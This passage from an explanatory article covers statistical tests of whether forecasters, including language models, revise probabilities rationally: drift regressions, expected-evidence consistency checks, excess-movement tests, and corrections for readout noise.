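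Testing many choices of z can also produce false positives. Someone who tries forty topics should expect about two to look significant at the 5% level by luck, so it's better to choose the topics before looking at the revisions. News also moves related forecasts together. One surprising product release could raise 200 AI forecasts in a week, which would be one surprise rather than 200 separate signs of drift. In their study of people forecasting world events, Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating revisions about the same event, or by the same person, as related when they calculated the uncertainty of their results.

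### Comparing revisions with later errors

A related regression uses outcomes. Economists associate it with Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who applied it to surveys of forecasters in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). It predicts the error of the latest forecast from the latest revision:

outcome − p(t) = c + k × [p(t) − p(t−1)] + e

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on a set of questions. When the evidence justifies 70%, it moves only to 60%, and when the evidence justifies 30%, it moves only to 40%. Events it puts at 60% happen 70% of the time, so a revision of +10 points leaves an average error of +10. Similarly, a revision of −10 leaves an average error of −10. Here k is 1, which means the evidence justified revisions twice as large as the forecaster made. A negative k would mean the revisions were too large.

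The outcome is the forecast's final value, so the error is the sum of all the revisions still to come. The regression is therefore a version of the previous-revision test with a longer second step. Nordhaus's definition of weak efficiency already required both errors and revisions to be uncorrelated with past revisions. The longer step matters when a forecaster moves to 60% and never looks at the question again, because there is no second revision to study. It also means researchers don't have to guess how long a correction takes. However, they must wait for the outcomes, so they can't yet apply the regression to forecasts about 2045.

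Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the average forecast of a survey, which can drift predictably even when every member responds correctly to the news they have seen. Suppose news that justifies raising a forecast from 40% to 60% reaches half of a panel in March and the other half in April. Each member makes one correct revision, but the average goes from 40% to 50% to 60%, so its first step predicts its second. A positive k for an average therefore doesn't show that any individual underreacted. The same problem can arise when a researcher averages forecasts from several language models that each search the web separately.

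### Asking for the possible revisions in advance

A researcher can test for predictable drift without waiting for new evidence by asking the forecaster for conditional probabilities. For an event A and a possible piece of evidence B, the researcher asks for P(A), P(B), P(A | B) and P(A | not B). By the formula in the first section, P(A) should equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by P(B) and 1 − P(B).

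If a forecaster gives P(B) = 0.4, P(A | B) = 0.7 and P(A | not B) = 0.3, then P(A) should be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. A forecaster that gives 0.55 for A is incoherent by 0.09, though the check doesn't show which of the four answers is wrong.

A trader can also turn the gap of 0.09 into a guaranteed profit. The trader sells the forecaster a ticket on A for 55 cents, then buys two conditional tickets on A, one for 70 cents that is refunded if B does not happen and one for 30 cents that is refunded if B does. The trader also buys 0.4 of a ticket on B for 16 cents. One of the conditional tickets is always refunded, and the other covers the ticket on A that the trader sold. If B happens, the trader makes 55 − 70 − 16 + 40 = 9 cents. If it doesn't, the trader makes 55 − 30 − 16 = 9 cents.

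In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran this expected-evidence check and nine others on language models. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated more from news articles, using only events after the models' training data ended. A language model rated how sensible it would be to combine each pair of questions, and GPT-4o wrote the conditional versions of the highest-rated pairs. The tested models answered each question in a separate query, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Most of them answered 500 sets of questions per check.

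Because the check doesn't require known outcomes, Paleka and colleagues also built a collection of questions that resolve by 2028. In one set, the first question is whether the space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the second is whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. The other two questions repeat the first, once assuming the Democrats win and once assuming they don't.

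Paleka and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The first is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices move with each trade, which keeps the profit finite. The second divides the gap by a measure of how much it might vary by chance. With a for P(A), b for P(A | B), c for P(A | not B) and d for P(B), the score is

v = |bd + c(1 − d) − a| / √[a(1 − a) + d²b(1 − b) + (1 − d)²c(1 − c) + (b − c)²d(1 − d) + 0.001]

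The 0.001 prevents division by zero, and the square root comes from imagining a coherent forecaster that estimates each probability by counting how often the event happens in repeated simulations. With 400 simulations per estimate, such a forecaster would score above 0.129 about 1% of the time, so Paleka and colleagues count anything higher as a violation. In the example above, the gap of 0.09 gives a score of 0.143, which counts as a violation. A forecast of 0.54 would have narrowly passed.

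By the profit measure, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, violated the check on 47% of the sets from forecasting sites and 45% of those from news articles. By the second measure, it violated the check on 69% and 63%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that answered without step-by-step reasoning, violated the check on only 27% of the news sets by the profit measure. This doesn't make it the better forecaster, because, as Paleka and colleagues note, a model that answers 50% to everything passes. A model that ignores the condition and gives the same probability for A in all three versions of the question also passes.

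The check was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, which is lower for better forecasters. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation was 0.77 using the second measure but only 0.20 using the profit measure. On the news questions, the correlations were 0.06 and −0.11, respectively. Violations of a simpler check, that P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B), had correlations with the Brier score between 0.69 and 0.92. These figures come from a small group of models.

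In another experiment, Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with nearby probabilities that left no guaranteed profit, repeating the procedure up to four times with new companion questions. Violations of the expected-evidence check fell from 27% to between 16% and 22%. Some remained because the procedure reconciled each question with a different companion. The Brier score improved from 0.185 to about 0.172, but Paleka and colleagues did not consider this clear evidence of better forecasting.

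These results come from 2024 models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, still broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Averaging ten runs removed roughly half of the measured inconsistency, so part of it was random variation between runs. They did not test conditional probabilities, so their results don't show whether newer models do better on the expected-evidence check.

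### Conditional answers and actual revisions

The expected-evidence check can replace a test of revisions only if a model's answer to "how likely is A, given B?" matches the forecast it would make after learning B. Paleka and colleagues call their checks "static", and left out a separate test of updating because they thought the conditional questions already covered it. But Goldstein warned that people's conditional probability today is not the probability they will hold after learning the condition, and this seems to apply at least as well to language models.

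One reason is that the model may treat the condition differently from real news. Consider the probability of a recession this year, given that the central bank cuts interest rates sharply. The cut is evidence that a recession is more likely, because central banks make such cuts when the economy is weakening. If the model instead estimates what the cut would cause, its answer may be lower, because cheap credit supports spending. A model that answers the causal question can fail the check and still revise its forecast sensibly when the bank announces a cut.

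Real evidence also contains more than the bare fact. A report that the Democrats have won the House will probably give the size of the majority and the Senate result, and a good forecaster should respond to these too. The extra details should balance out over many reports, but they can make any single comparison misleading. Format may also matter, since a model might give a long article more or less weight than a short clause beginning with "given that".

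A model can also pass the static check and then respond too weakly to real evidence. Suppose it gives the coherent forecast of 46% in the example above. After a report that B has happened, it moves to 58% instead of the 70% it gave as its conditional answer. After a report that B has not happened, it moves to 38% instead of 30%. Both revisions are half the size its conditional answers implied, but the weighted average of the new forecasts, 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 38, is still 46%. The expected revision is therefore zero, and the martingale property holds for this step too. To find the discrepancy, a researcher would have to give the conditional question to one copy of the model and the actual report to another, and compare their forecasts.

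## How can excess volatility be detected?

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested the theory that the stock market's price is the best available forecast of its future dividends, discounted at a constant rate. For each year from 1871 to 1979, Shiller calculated what the market would have been worth to an investor who knew all the later dividends. The error of a best forecast can't be correlated with the forecast, because anyone who noticed the correlation could use it to improve the forecast. The variance of these perfect-foresight values must therefore equal the variance of the prices plus the variance of the errors, so the prices should vary less than the values they forecast.

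In fact, prices varied far more. The market collapsed between 1929 and 1932, for example, but dividends were well below their long-run trend in only four years of the Depression. This doesn't show that investors overreacted unless the theory of prices is right, because prices can also swing when the discount rate changes, even if expected dividends don't. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) avoid this difficulty by testing probabilities directly, which needs no theory of markets.

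### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Movement is the sum of squared revisions over a period. If a forecast goes from 50% to 70% and then to 60%, its movement is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty over the period, which in this example is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. It is negative if the forecast ends closer to 50% than it began. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction, or 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 in this example.

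A forecaster who keeps changing its mind should be learning something, and a forecaster who is learning should become more certain. The martingale property makes this exact. For a single revision from p to p′, excess movement is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

= 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′

= (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The value of 2p − 1 is fixed once the forecaster states p, and under the martingale property the expected value of p − p′ is zero. Expected excess movement is therefore zero for every revision and for the total over any series of revisions. In the notation of the last section, this is a test for drift with z = 1 − 2p.

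If the period lasts until the outcome is known, the final uncertainty is zero. Expected movement over the whole period then equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), however the evidence arrives. With two fair coins and the event "two heads", the forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. The four possible sequences are equally likely:

| Coins | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
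| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, as it should be, although no single sequence has that value.

The changes must be squared because no limit on the total distance a forecast travels could separate rational forecasters from erratic ones. The one-point random walk described earlier takes 2,500 steps on average, so its expected movement is 2,500 × 0.01², or 0.25. A forecaster who starts at 50% and learns the answer in one step has the same expected movement. But the random walk travels 2,500 points on average and the other forecast only 50, and with smaller steps a rational forecast could travel any distance.

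The result also holds if a researcher sees only some of the forecasts. Recording every second forecast changes the movement on any one path, but expected movement still equals expected uncertainty reduction. Tests based on the previous revision depend much more on how often the researcher records forecasts.

### What a single path can show

Movement is never negative, so its average limits how often it can be large. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25. If the movement exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.25. A single path with movement above 5 is therefore enough to reject rational updating at the 5% level.

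Augenblick and Rabin reduce this cutoff to 2.69 by also limiting the variance of movement, and to 2.07 with a longer proof. Their numerical search suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31, but they have not proved this. For a sense of scale, suppose a forecast starts at 50%, rises to 80%, and then swings between 80% and 20%. The rise from 50% to 80% adds 0.09 to movement, and each swing in either direction adds 0.36.

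| Cutoff for a forecast starting at 50% | Basis | Swings needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Average movement only | 14 |
| 2.69 | Average and variance | 8 |
| 2.07 | Longer proof | 6 |
| About 1.31 | Numerical search, unproved | 4 |

The cutoffs depend on the starting forecast. A forecast that starts at 10% has less uncertainty to resolve, and the second method gives a cutoff of 1.64 instead of 2.69. The cutoffs also apply before the outcome is known, since further revisions can only add to movement.

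The commenters who said we could reject some volatile election forecasts without knowing the model behind them were right. A forecast that starts at 50% and jumps between 1% and 99% exceeds the 2.07 cutoff on its second full swing. But paths that look erratic usually stay below the cutoff. Abigail, whose probability of a Republican victory went from 35% to 54%, 78% and 44%, has a movement of 0.21 so far. A rational forecaster who starts at 35% will have an average movement of 0.23 by the time the result is known.

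The cutoffs are conservative because they cover every way that evidence might arrive. If we knew that the evidence was a long series of independent clues, each pointing to the right answer 75% of the time, the 5% cutoff for a forecast starting at 50% would be about 0.65.

Too little movement on one path is never enough to reject rationality. In the earlier example, an event has a 50% chance of happening within 12 months and a constant hazard. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls from 50% to zero in monthly steps of 3 to 6 points, and total movement is only 0.022, or about 0.0007 with daily revisions. A rational forecaster produces such a path half the time. The other paths contain a large jump, which raises average movement to 0.25, but a researcher with only one path may not see such a jump.

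With many paths, too little movement can also be detected. If forecasts on 200 independent questions start at 50% and run until the outcomes are known, their total movement should average 50. Augenblick and Rabin show that it will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. For 20 questions, the same method gives an upper limit of 16.2 but no useful lower limit.

These ranges are wide because they also allow for the worst case. In practice, a researcher averages the excess movement across all revisions and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This test relies on an approximation that can fail in small samples. The researcher can also divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justifies, and a ratio of 0.9 means 10% less.

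### Why a forecast year is harder to test

Many forecasts give a quantity, such as the year in which something will happen, instead of a probability. If the forecaster reports the quantity's expected value, the martingale property still applies, but we can no longer judge from the forecasts alone how much movement is too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however volatile, there is some situation in which a rational forecaster would almost certainly report that series.

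Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. This would be extraordinary for a probability, but it need not be for the expected value of a quantity that could turn out to be plus or minus ten billion. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 can be nearly certain if there is also a tiny chance of a jump to plus ten billion, because the two balance in expectation. In the same way, a rise from 0.01 to 0.99 can be nearly certain if there is a tiny chance of a drop to minus ten billion.

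The missing information is the variance that the forecaster assigns to the quantity. Expected movement, the sum of squared revisions, equals the expected fall in that variance. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so it can be calculated from the probability. When the forecast is of a year, the forecaster has to report the variance separately. If a forecaster expects an event in 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance is 100, and the squared revisions should add up to 100 on average by the time the date is known. Four five-year revisions would give that total, so they would be normal. With a standard deviation of 3 years, the variance is only 9, and a single five-year revision would contribute 25.

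Published forecasts of when an event will happen often give the median year, which need not be a martingale. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in 2030 and a 40% chance of happening in 2060, and the forecaster will soon learn which. The median is now 2030 and will either stay there or jump to 2060, so its expected revision is +12 years even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The mean is 2042 and has an expected revision of zero. It's simpler to ask for the probability that the event will happen by 2040, since the ordinary test then applies.

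The test extends to questions with several possible answers. A researcher can treat each answer as its own yes-or-no event, then add up the movement and the uncertainty reduction separately across all the answers.

### The link to the Martingale Score

Since excess movement equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), it is positive on average when forecasts tend to return towards 50% and negative when they tend to move further away. This makes the test a close relative of the Martingale Score, the slope of revisions on the earlier forecast. If every revision equals b(p − ½), then

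mean excess movement = −2b × mean of (p − ½)²

A positive slope (entrenchment) therefore means too little movement. The model in the last section revised its forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 17%, 39%, 61% and 83%, a slope of +0.1. The mean of (p − ½)² is 0.05, so mean excess movement is −2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.01. Subtracting the average fall in uncertainty from average movement gives the same answer, 0.0005 − 0.0105 = −0.01.

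The two tests can disagree when the revisions don't balance around 50%. In general, mean excess movement is

−2 × [M × V + (p̄ − ½) × r̄]

where M is the Martingale Score, V is the variance of the earlier forecasts, p̄ is their mean, and r̄ is the mean revision. Suppose a set of forecasts averages 30% and every one of them rises by 3 points. The Martingale Score is zero, but mean excess movement is +0.012 because the forecasts have all drifted, on average, towards 50%. Excess movement also stays the same when a researcher rewords a question to ask about the opposite event, since 2p − 1 and p − p′ both change sign. The Martingale Score can change if the researcher rewords only some of the questions.

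The test cannot detect biased revisions from a forecast of 50%, because 2p − 1 is zero there. A forecaster could move from 50% to 75% on every question and show no excess movement at that step. Checking the mean revision would reveal the problem, because it would be 25 percentage points instead of zero.

"Too little movement" can also be misleading, because it means too little for the certainty gained. If a model moves from 60% to 90% without any new evidence, its movement is 0.09, which is large, but its uncertainty falls by 0.15, so its excess movement is −0.06. If only 60% of these events happen, including the outcomes adds large corrections, and the average excess movement over the whole path becomes +0.18. The same overconfidence can therefore appear as too little or too much movement, depending on whether the data include the outcomes.

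### Which errors cause too much or too little movement

Augenblick and Rabin study four errors using a rule for updating odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Under Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A biased forecaster instead uses

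new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The forecaster overreacts to the evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1. An α below 1 represents base-rate neglect, in which the forecaster gives its earlier belief too little weight. An α above 1 represents a form of confirmation bias, in which it gives that belief too much weight.

If a forecaster correctly starts at 20% and receives one clue that is right 80% of the time, the clue will be favourable with probability 32%. The table shows the forecast after each kind of clue, followed by expected movement and uncertainty reduction.

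| Forecaster | After favourable clue | After unfavourable clue | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 5.9% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 1.5% | 0.138 | 0.098 | +0.040 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 33% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.022 | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 67% | 11% | 0.075 | 0.022 | +0.053 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 1.5% | 0.023 | 0.098 | −0.075 |

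Overreaction pulls forecasts towards 50% on average, even though it makes them more extreme after either clue, because the two errors are unequal. After an unfavourable clue, the forecast is only 4 points too low, since the correct forecast is 5.9% and can't go below zero. After a favourable clue, it is 30 points too high. The average forecast after the clue is therefore 27%, up from 20%.

Overreaction and base-rate neglect both cause too much movement, so the sign of excess movement can't distinguish them. The table shows how one could tell them apart by using the correct forecasts for comparison. Overreaction makes a forecaster more certain than Bayes' rule warrants, while base-rate neglect makes it less certain. But in most real applications, nobody knows the correct forecasts.

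It is also hard to infer a cause from the size of the ratio. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 50% and received 20 clues, each right 75% of the time, before learning the answer. When they varied β, the weight on new evidence, the ratio nearly equaled β. It was 1.27 when β was 1.25 and 0.73 when β was 0.75. But when they lowered α, which makes the forecaster forget earlier evidence, the ratio rose to 1.14 at an α of 0.95 and 2.44 at 0.75. Even slight forgetting can produce a lot of movement because the forecaster never settles. Confirmation bias had a weaker effect, with ratios between 0.87 and 0.92.

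The test was much better at detecting these errors than a test based on the previous revision. With 100 simulated questions, it detected modest underreaction 63% of the time (versus 14%), overreaction 62% (versus 14%) and base-rate neglect 70% (versus 24%). But it detected the forecaster with the wrong starting probability, described in the last section, only 6% of the time.

### People, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

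Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large sets of forecasts that ran until the outcome was known.

| Forecasts | Events | Number of forecasts | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 people forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 926,083 | 0.931 |
| Betfair prices during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

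The forecasters were volunteers in a tournament, recruited through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni lists. They chose which questions to answer and could update whenever they liked. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters individually showed excess movement. Excluding the final step to the known outcome, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was 1.32, so surprise at the results does not fully explain the excess.

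Excess movement also seems to be a fairly stable trait. A person's excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and at 0.71 among people who made more than the average number of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin concluded that random error in the recorded forecasts would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Their simulations suggest that people could reach a ratio of 1.20 by giving evidence about 20% too much weight, or by giving their earlier beliefs only 5% to 10% too little weight.

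FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. It looks up similar situations from about the previous ten years and reports how often teams in that position won. When a San Diego player tied a game with a home run in May 2008, the estimate for San Diego jumped from 26.8% to 59.6%. Overall, the forecasts moved about 7% too little, a small shortfall that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

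Augenblick and Rabin suggest how a sensible algorithm could fail the test. The game may have changed, so that a lead that used to win 90% of games now wins more. A narrow category may contain too few past games, which adds noise to the estimates. Or the categories may be too broad. If teams leading 2–0 always won while teams leading 2–1 won 75% of the time, the algorithm's forecast would drop from 100% to 75% after the opponent scored, because it ignores the earlier 2–0 lead. In their examples, only the changed game would produce too little movement. With broad categories, the algorithm could still be calibrated, like the forgetful forecaster in the first section.

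Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against each other, and its odds imply probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin used bets on the winners of matches in five sports, keeping only the first trade in each minute to limit high-frequency noise. The ratio was 1.046, and fell to 1.012 without very small trades. By sport, it ranged from 0.99 in basketball to 1.16 in American football. These prices nearly satisfy the martingale property on average, but they combine the beliefs of many traders, so they don't show that any individual trader updates rationally.

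### Weak and strong evidence

A ratio close to 1 can also hide errors that cancel out. In the Betfair data, prices moved too much early in a match and too little towards the end. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute this to differences in the strength of the evidence. People usually know which way a piece of news should move their forecast but are unsure how far. If they hedge by treating all news as closer to medium strength than it is, they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

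In their simplest experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed each of 500 people a card from it. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, so the suit was a clue to which deck the computer had picked. When the decks were very similar, people responded as if the clue were about twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, they responded too little. In a working-paper version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) fit the results with a curve:

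perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the logarithm of the odds that the clue justifies. On this curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 51% moves them to about 52%, while a card that should move them to 90% moves them only to about 83%. The switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at 64%. Earlier experiments of this type almost always found underreaction, but none of the 21 papers in a standard survey had used a single clue that justified less than 60%.

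A second experiment asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a fictional game went on. A basket that gives a team the lead should change this estimate only a little in the first quarter but a lot in the fourth. The fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, compared with estimates from real game data.

No such standard exists for market prices, so Augenblick and colleagues used excess movement instead. They took the time left before the outcome as a rough guide to the strength of the news, since today's news usually provides little information about share prices in three months but a lot about share prices tomorrow. In betting on about 260,000 sporting events, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early on and fell below it near the end. They found a similar pattern in roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American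 companies. Prices moved too much until about two weeks before the options expired, after which movement equaled or fell below uncertainty reduction. The evidence from options is less direct, because their prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs.

Strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes that people first simplify a situation by focusing on its most noticeable features and then process the evidence imprecisely, which leads to more overreaction in complex situations. The kind of question may matter too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people given the same information underreacted when judging the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting future outcomes.

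Calculating excess movement separately for questions close to resolution and questions far from it can reveal errors that pooling them would hide. Most news about an event in 2045 is weak evidence, so a forecaster who, like people, overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence would move too much on that question and too little on one that closes next week. If the two were pooled, these errors could cancel out and give a ratio of exactly 1.

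## How do noise and small samples distort the tests?

The tests for drift and excess movement use recorded forecasts, which can change even when the underlying forecast hasn't. A language model asked the same question twice, with nothing new in the prompt, may answer 55% and then 62%. This readout noise can make a rational forecaster fail both tests. A larger sample doesn't remove the error and only makes the wrong result more precise.

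### Where the noise comes from

Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different number. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models choose chemistry and biology experiments, and ran four at a temperature of 1.0, the provider's default. Rewording a question or rounding can also change the answer.

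Some studies add another source of noise by using a second model as a judge. He and colleagues distrusted models' self-reported confidence, so they had a judge such as GPT-4o score the belief expressed in the reasoning. Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from each model's reasoning, the probability that the model gave to each ingredient or setting being part of the best experiment. When they repeated some of this work with two other judges, the new scores correlated with the originals at above 0.8. This agreement is good but leaves room for noise, and it can't reveal errors that all the judges make.

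### How noise imitates overreaction

Suppose the recorded forecast is q(t) = p(t) + e(t), where p(t) is the true forecast and e(t) is an error with variance s². The error averages zero whatever the true forecast is, and each recording has a fresh, independent error. The recorded revision is then

q(t+1) − q(t) = [p(t+1) − p(t)] + e(t+1) − e(t)

The error e(t) raises the earlier forecast and lowers the revision by the same amount. A reading that is too high by luck will therefore tend to precede a fall, and one that is too low will tend to precede a rise. For a rational forecaster, the covariance between the recorded revision and the recorded earlier forecast is −s² instead of zero. If V is the variance of the true forecasts across questions, the variance of the recorded ones is V + s², so with many questions the Martingale Score approaches

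−s² / (V + s²)

With V = 0.05 and a noise standard deviation of 5 points, s² is 0.0025 and the score is about −0.048. The bias is larger when the true forecasts are closer together. With V = 0.01, the same noise gives a score of −0.2.

Noise can also hide entrenchment. If the true slope is M, the recorded slope is (MV − s²)/(V + s²). In the example with V = 0.05, a model with a true slope of +0.05 would have a recorded slope of zero. Independent noise can't produce a positive score in a large sample, so a positive score is harder to dismiss as noise than a negative one.

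Noise adds an average of 2s² to movement at each step, because that is the mean of [e(t+1) − e(t)]². It also lowers the recorded uncertainty, q(1 − q), by an average of s², but this happens at both the start and end of the period, so the average uncertainty reduction doesn't change. Excess movement therefore rises by an average of 2s² per step. With 5-point noise, ten steps add 0.05, a fifth of the total movement expected from a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps forecasting until the outcome is known.

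Noise has a smaller effect if forecasts soon approach 0% or 100%, where there is less room for error. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a rational forecaster who started at 50% and received 20 fairly strong clues. They added noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points at 50% and less towards 0% and 100%. The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction rose only from 1 to 1.084. Rounding had less predictable effects. Rounding to the nearest 10 points gave a ratio of 1.094, but rounding to the nearest 5 gave ratios from 0.986 to 1.050, depending on the strength of the clues.

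### Correcting the two tests

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the forecast from one step earlier, q(t−1), as an instrument. Their corrected score is

covariance of q(t+1) − q(t) with q(t−1), divided by covariance of q(t) with q(t−1)

The error in q(t−1) doesn't appear in q(t) or q(t+1), so it doesn't bias either covariance. A rational forecaster should score zero, because q(t−1) can't predict the direction of a later revision. This method needs at least three forecasts of each event, and it becomes erratic if q(t−1) and q(t) are only weakly related.

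An experiment with one forecast before some reasoning and one after has no third forecast to use as the instrument. A researcher can instead ask for the "before" forecast twice, in separate queries, then use one answer to calculate the revision and the other as the instrument.

To correct excess movement for noise, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from pairs of consecutive revisions. Suppose the true forecast stays at 60% but the recordings are 60%, 65% and 60%. The error in the middle recording creates a rise of 5 points and then a fall of 5 points. Because each error shifts two neighbouring revisions in opposite directions, the average product of neighbouring revisions for a rational forecaster is −s², where s² is the variance of the recording error. Akke and colleagues multiply the average product by −2 to get 2s², which they subtract from excess movement at each step. If the estimate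 is negative, they subtract nothing.

They tested both corrections on a simulated forecaster that had to identify a hidden combination of components from noisy clues. The forecaster applied Bayes' rule exactly, so its true forecasts satisfied the martingale property. They then added independent noise to these forecasts, at the level they had estimated for the language models, and ran 300 simulations.

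| | Before correction | Predicted effect of noise | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.0352 | −0.0397 | +0.0021 |
| Excess movement per step | +0.0241 | +0.0250 | −0.0013 |

Without correction, both tests would have indicated that a perfectly rational forecaster overreacts. After correction, neither result differed significantly from zero. Akke and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.8 found the bias in both tests while searching for bugs, though its proposed fix didn't remove all of it. Augenblick and Rabin had already derived the 2s² term, but they used it to judge how much noise would explain their results, not to correct them.

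### When the corrections fail

The simulation used the kind of noise the corrections assume, but real errors may carry over from one recording to the next, for example because a judge misreads a phrase the model keeps using. An error that stays the same does little harm, since it cancels out of every revision. Partial carry-over is worse. If half of each error carries over to the next recording, a quarter to the one after that, and so on, both corrections remove only half of the bias. With V = 0.05 and 5-point noise, the slope would be about −0.024 before correction and −0.012 after.

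A judge's errors may also depend on the kind of text it reads. The end of a piece of reasoning usually sounds more confident than the beginning. If a judge mistakes a confident tone for a more extreme probability, it will record entrenchment even if the model's forecast hasn't changed. He et al. report consistent results across several judges, but those judges could all be making the same mistake.

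Noise also biases recorded forecasts near 0% and 100%, because recordings can't go past those limits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and any reading outside the limits is recorded as the nearest limit, recordings of a true 0% forecast will average 2%, and recordings of a true 100% forecast will average 98%. A rational forecaster at 10% who is about to learn the answer will next forecast 0% nine times in ten and 100% one time in ten, so the recorded average will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.6%. This looks like an upward drift of 1.6 points, and averaging many recordings won't remove it. Akke and colleagues repeated their simulation with many forecasts near the limits, and the corrected results were still close to zero, so the problem may often be small.

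The corrections can also remove real overreaction. Suppose a model overshoots by a random amount each time it reads the news, then returns to a sensible forecast at the next date. The overshoots behave exactly like independent noise, so both corrections remove them. If the model instead revises too slowly, consecutive revisions tend to go in the same direction. The noise estimate is then too low, so the movement correction subtracts too little.

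Language models offer a better option, because a researcher can measure much of the noise directly. The researcher can measure sampling variance by asking the same question many times on the same day, the effect of phrasing by varying the wording, and the judge's randomness by rerunning it on the same text. The researcher can then subtract 2s² without assuming anything about the model's revisions. Averaging ten independent answers also divides s² by ten, which would reduce the slope bias in the example above from −0.048 to −0.005.

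### When random error is itself a fault

Augenblick and Rabin are reluctant to treat all noise as a nuisance. They argue that if a person's beliefs really fluctuate at random by large amounts, it may be right to conclude that the person isn't rational.

Whether to correct for a language model's sampling noise depends on which forecaster we want to test. A user who asks once a day and gets 40% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, without any news, has received incoherent forecasts. Sampling noise is therefore a fault in a system that gives users single answers, and correcting for it would make the system look better than it is. If the system averages 50 answers before it reports a forecast, only the noise left in the average matters. Users never see the judge's score, so researchers should always remove the judge's noise. They should report results both with and without sampling noise.

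Researchers who study people usually can't repeat a question 50 times, so they calculate how large the noise would have to be to explain the results. In the forecasting tournament described in the last section, average excess movement was 0.0137 per revision. For noise alone to explain this, its variance would have to be half that, which means a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Errors must be smaller near 0% and 100%, so the standard deviation at a forecast of 50% would have to be about 13 points. Augenblick and Rabin therefore judged noise an implausible explanation.

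Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a much larger discrepancy in Americans' wage expectations. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey asked people about the best job offer they might receive in the next four months. Respondents assigned probabilities to six wage ranges, then answered again four months later, and in some cases a third time. Among 2,456 people, average movement was 0.936 and average uncertainty reduction was 0.181, so movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction.

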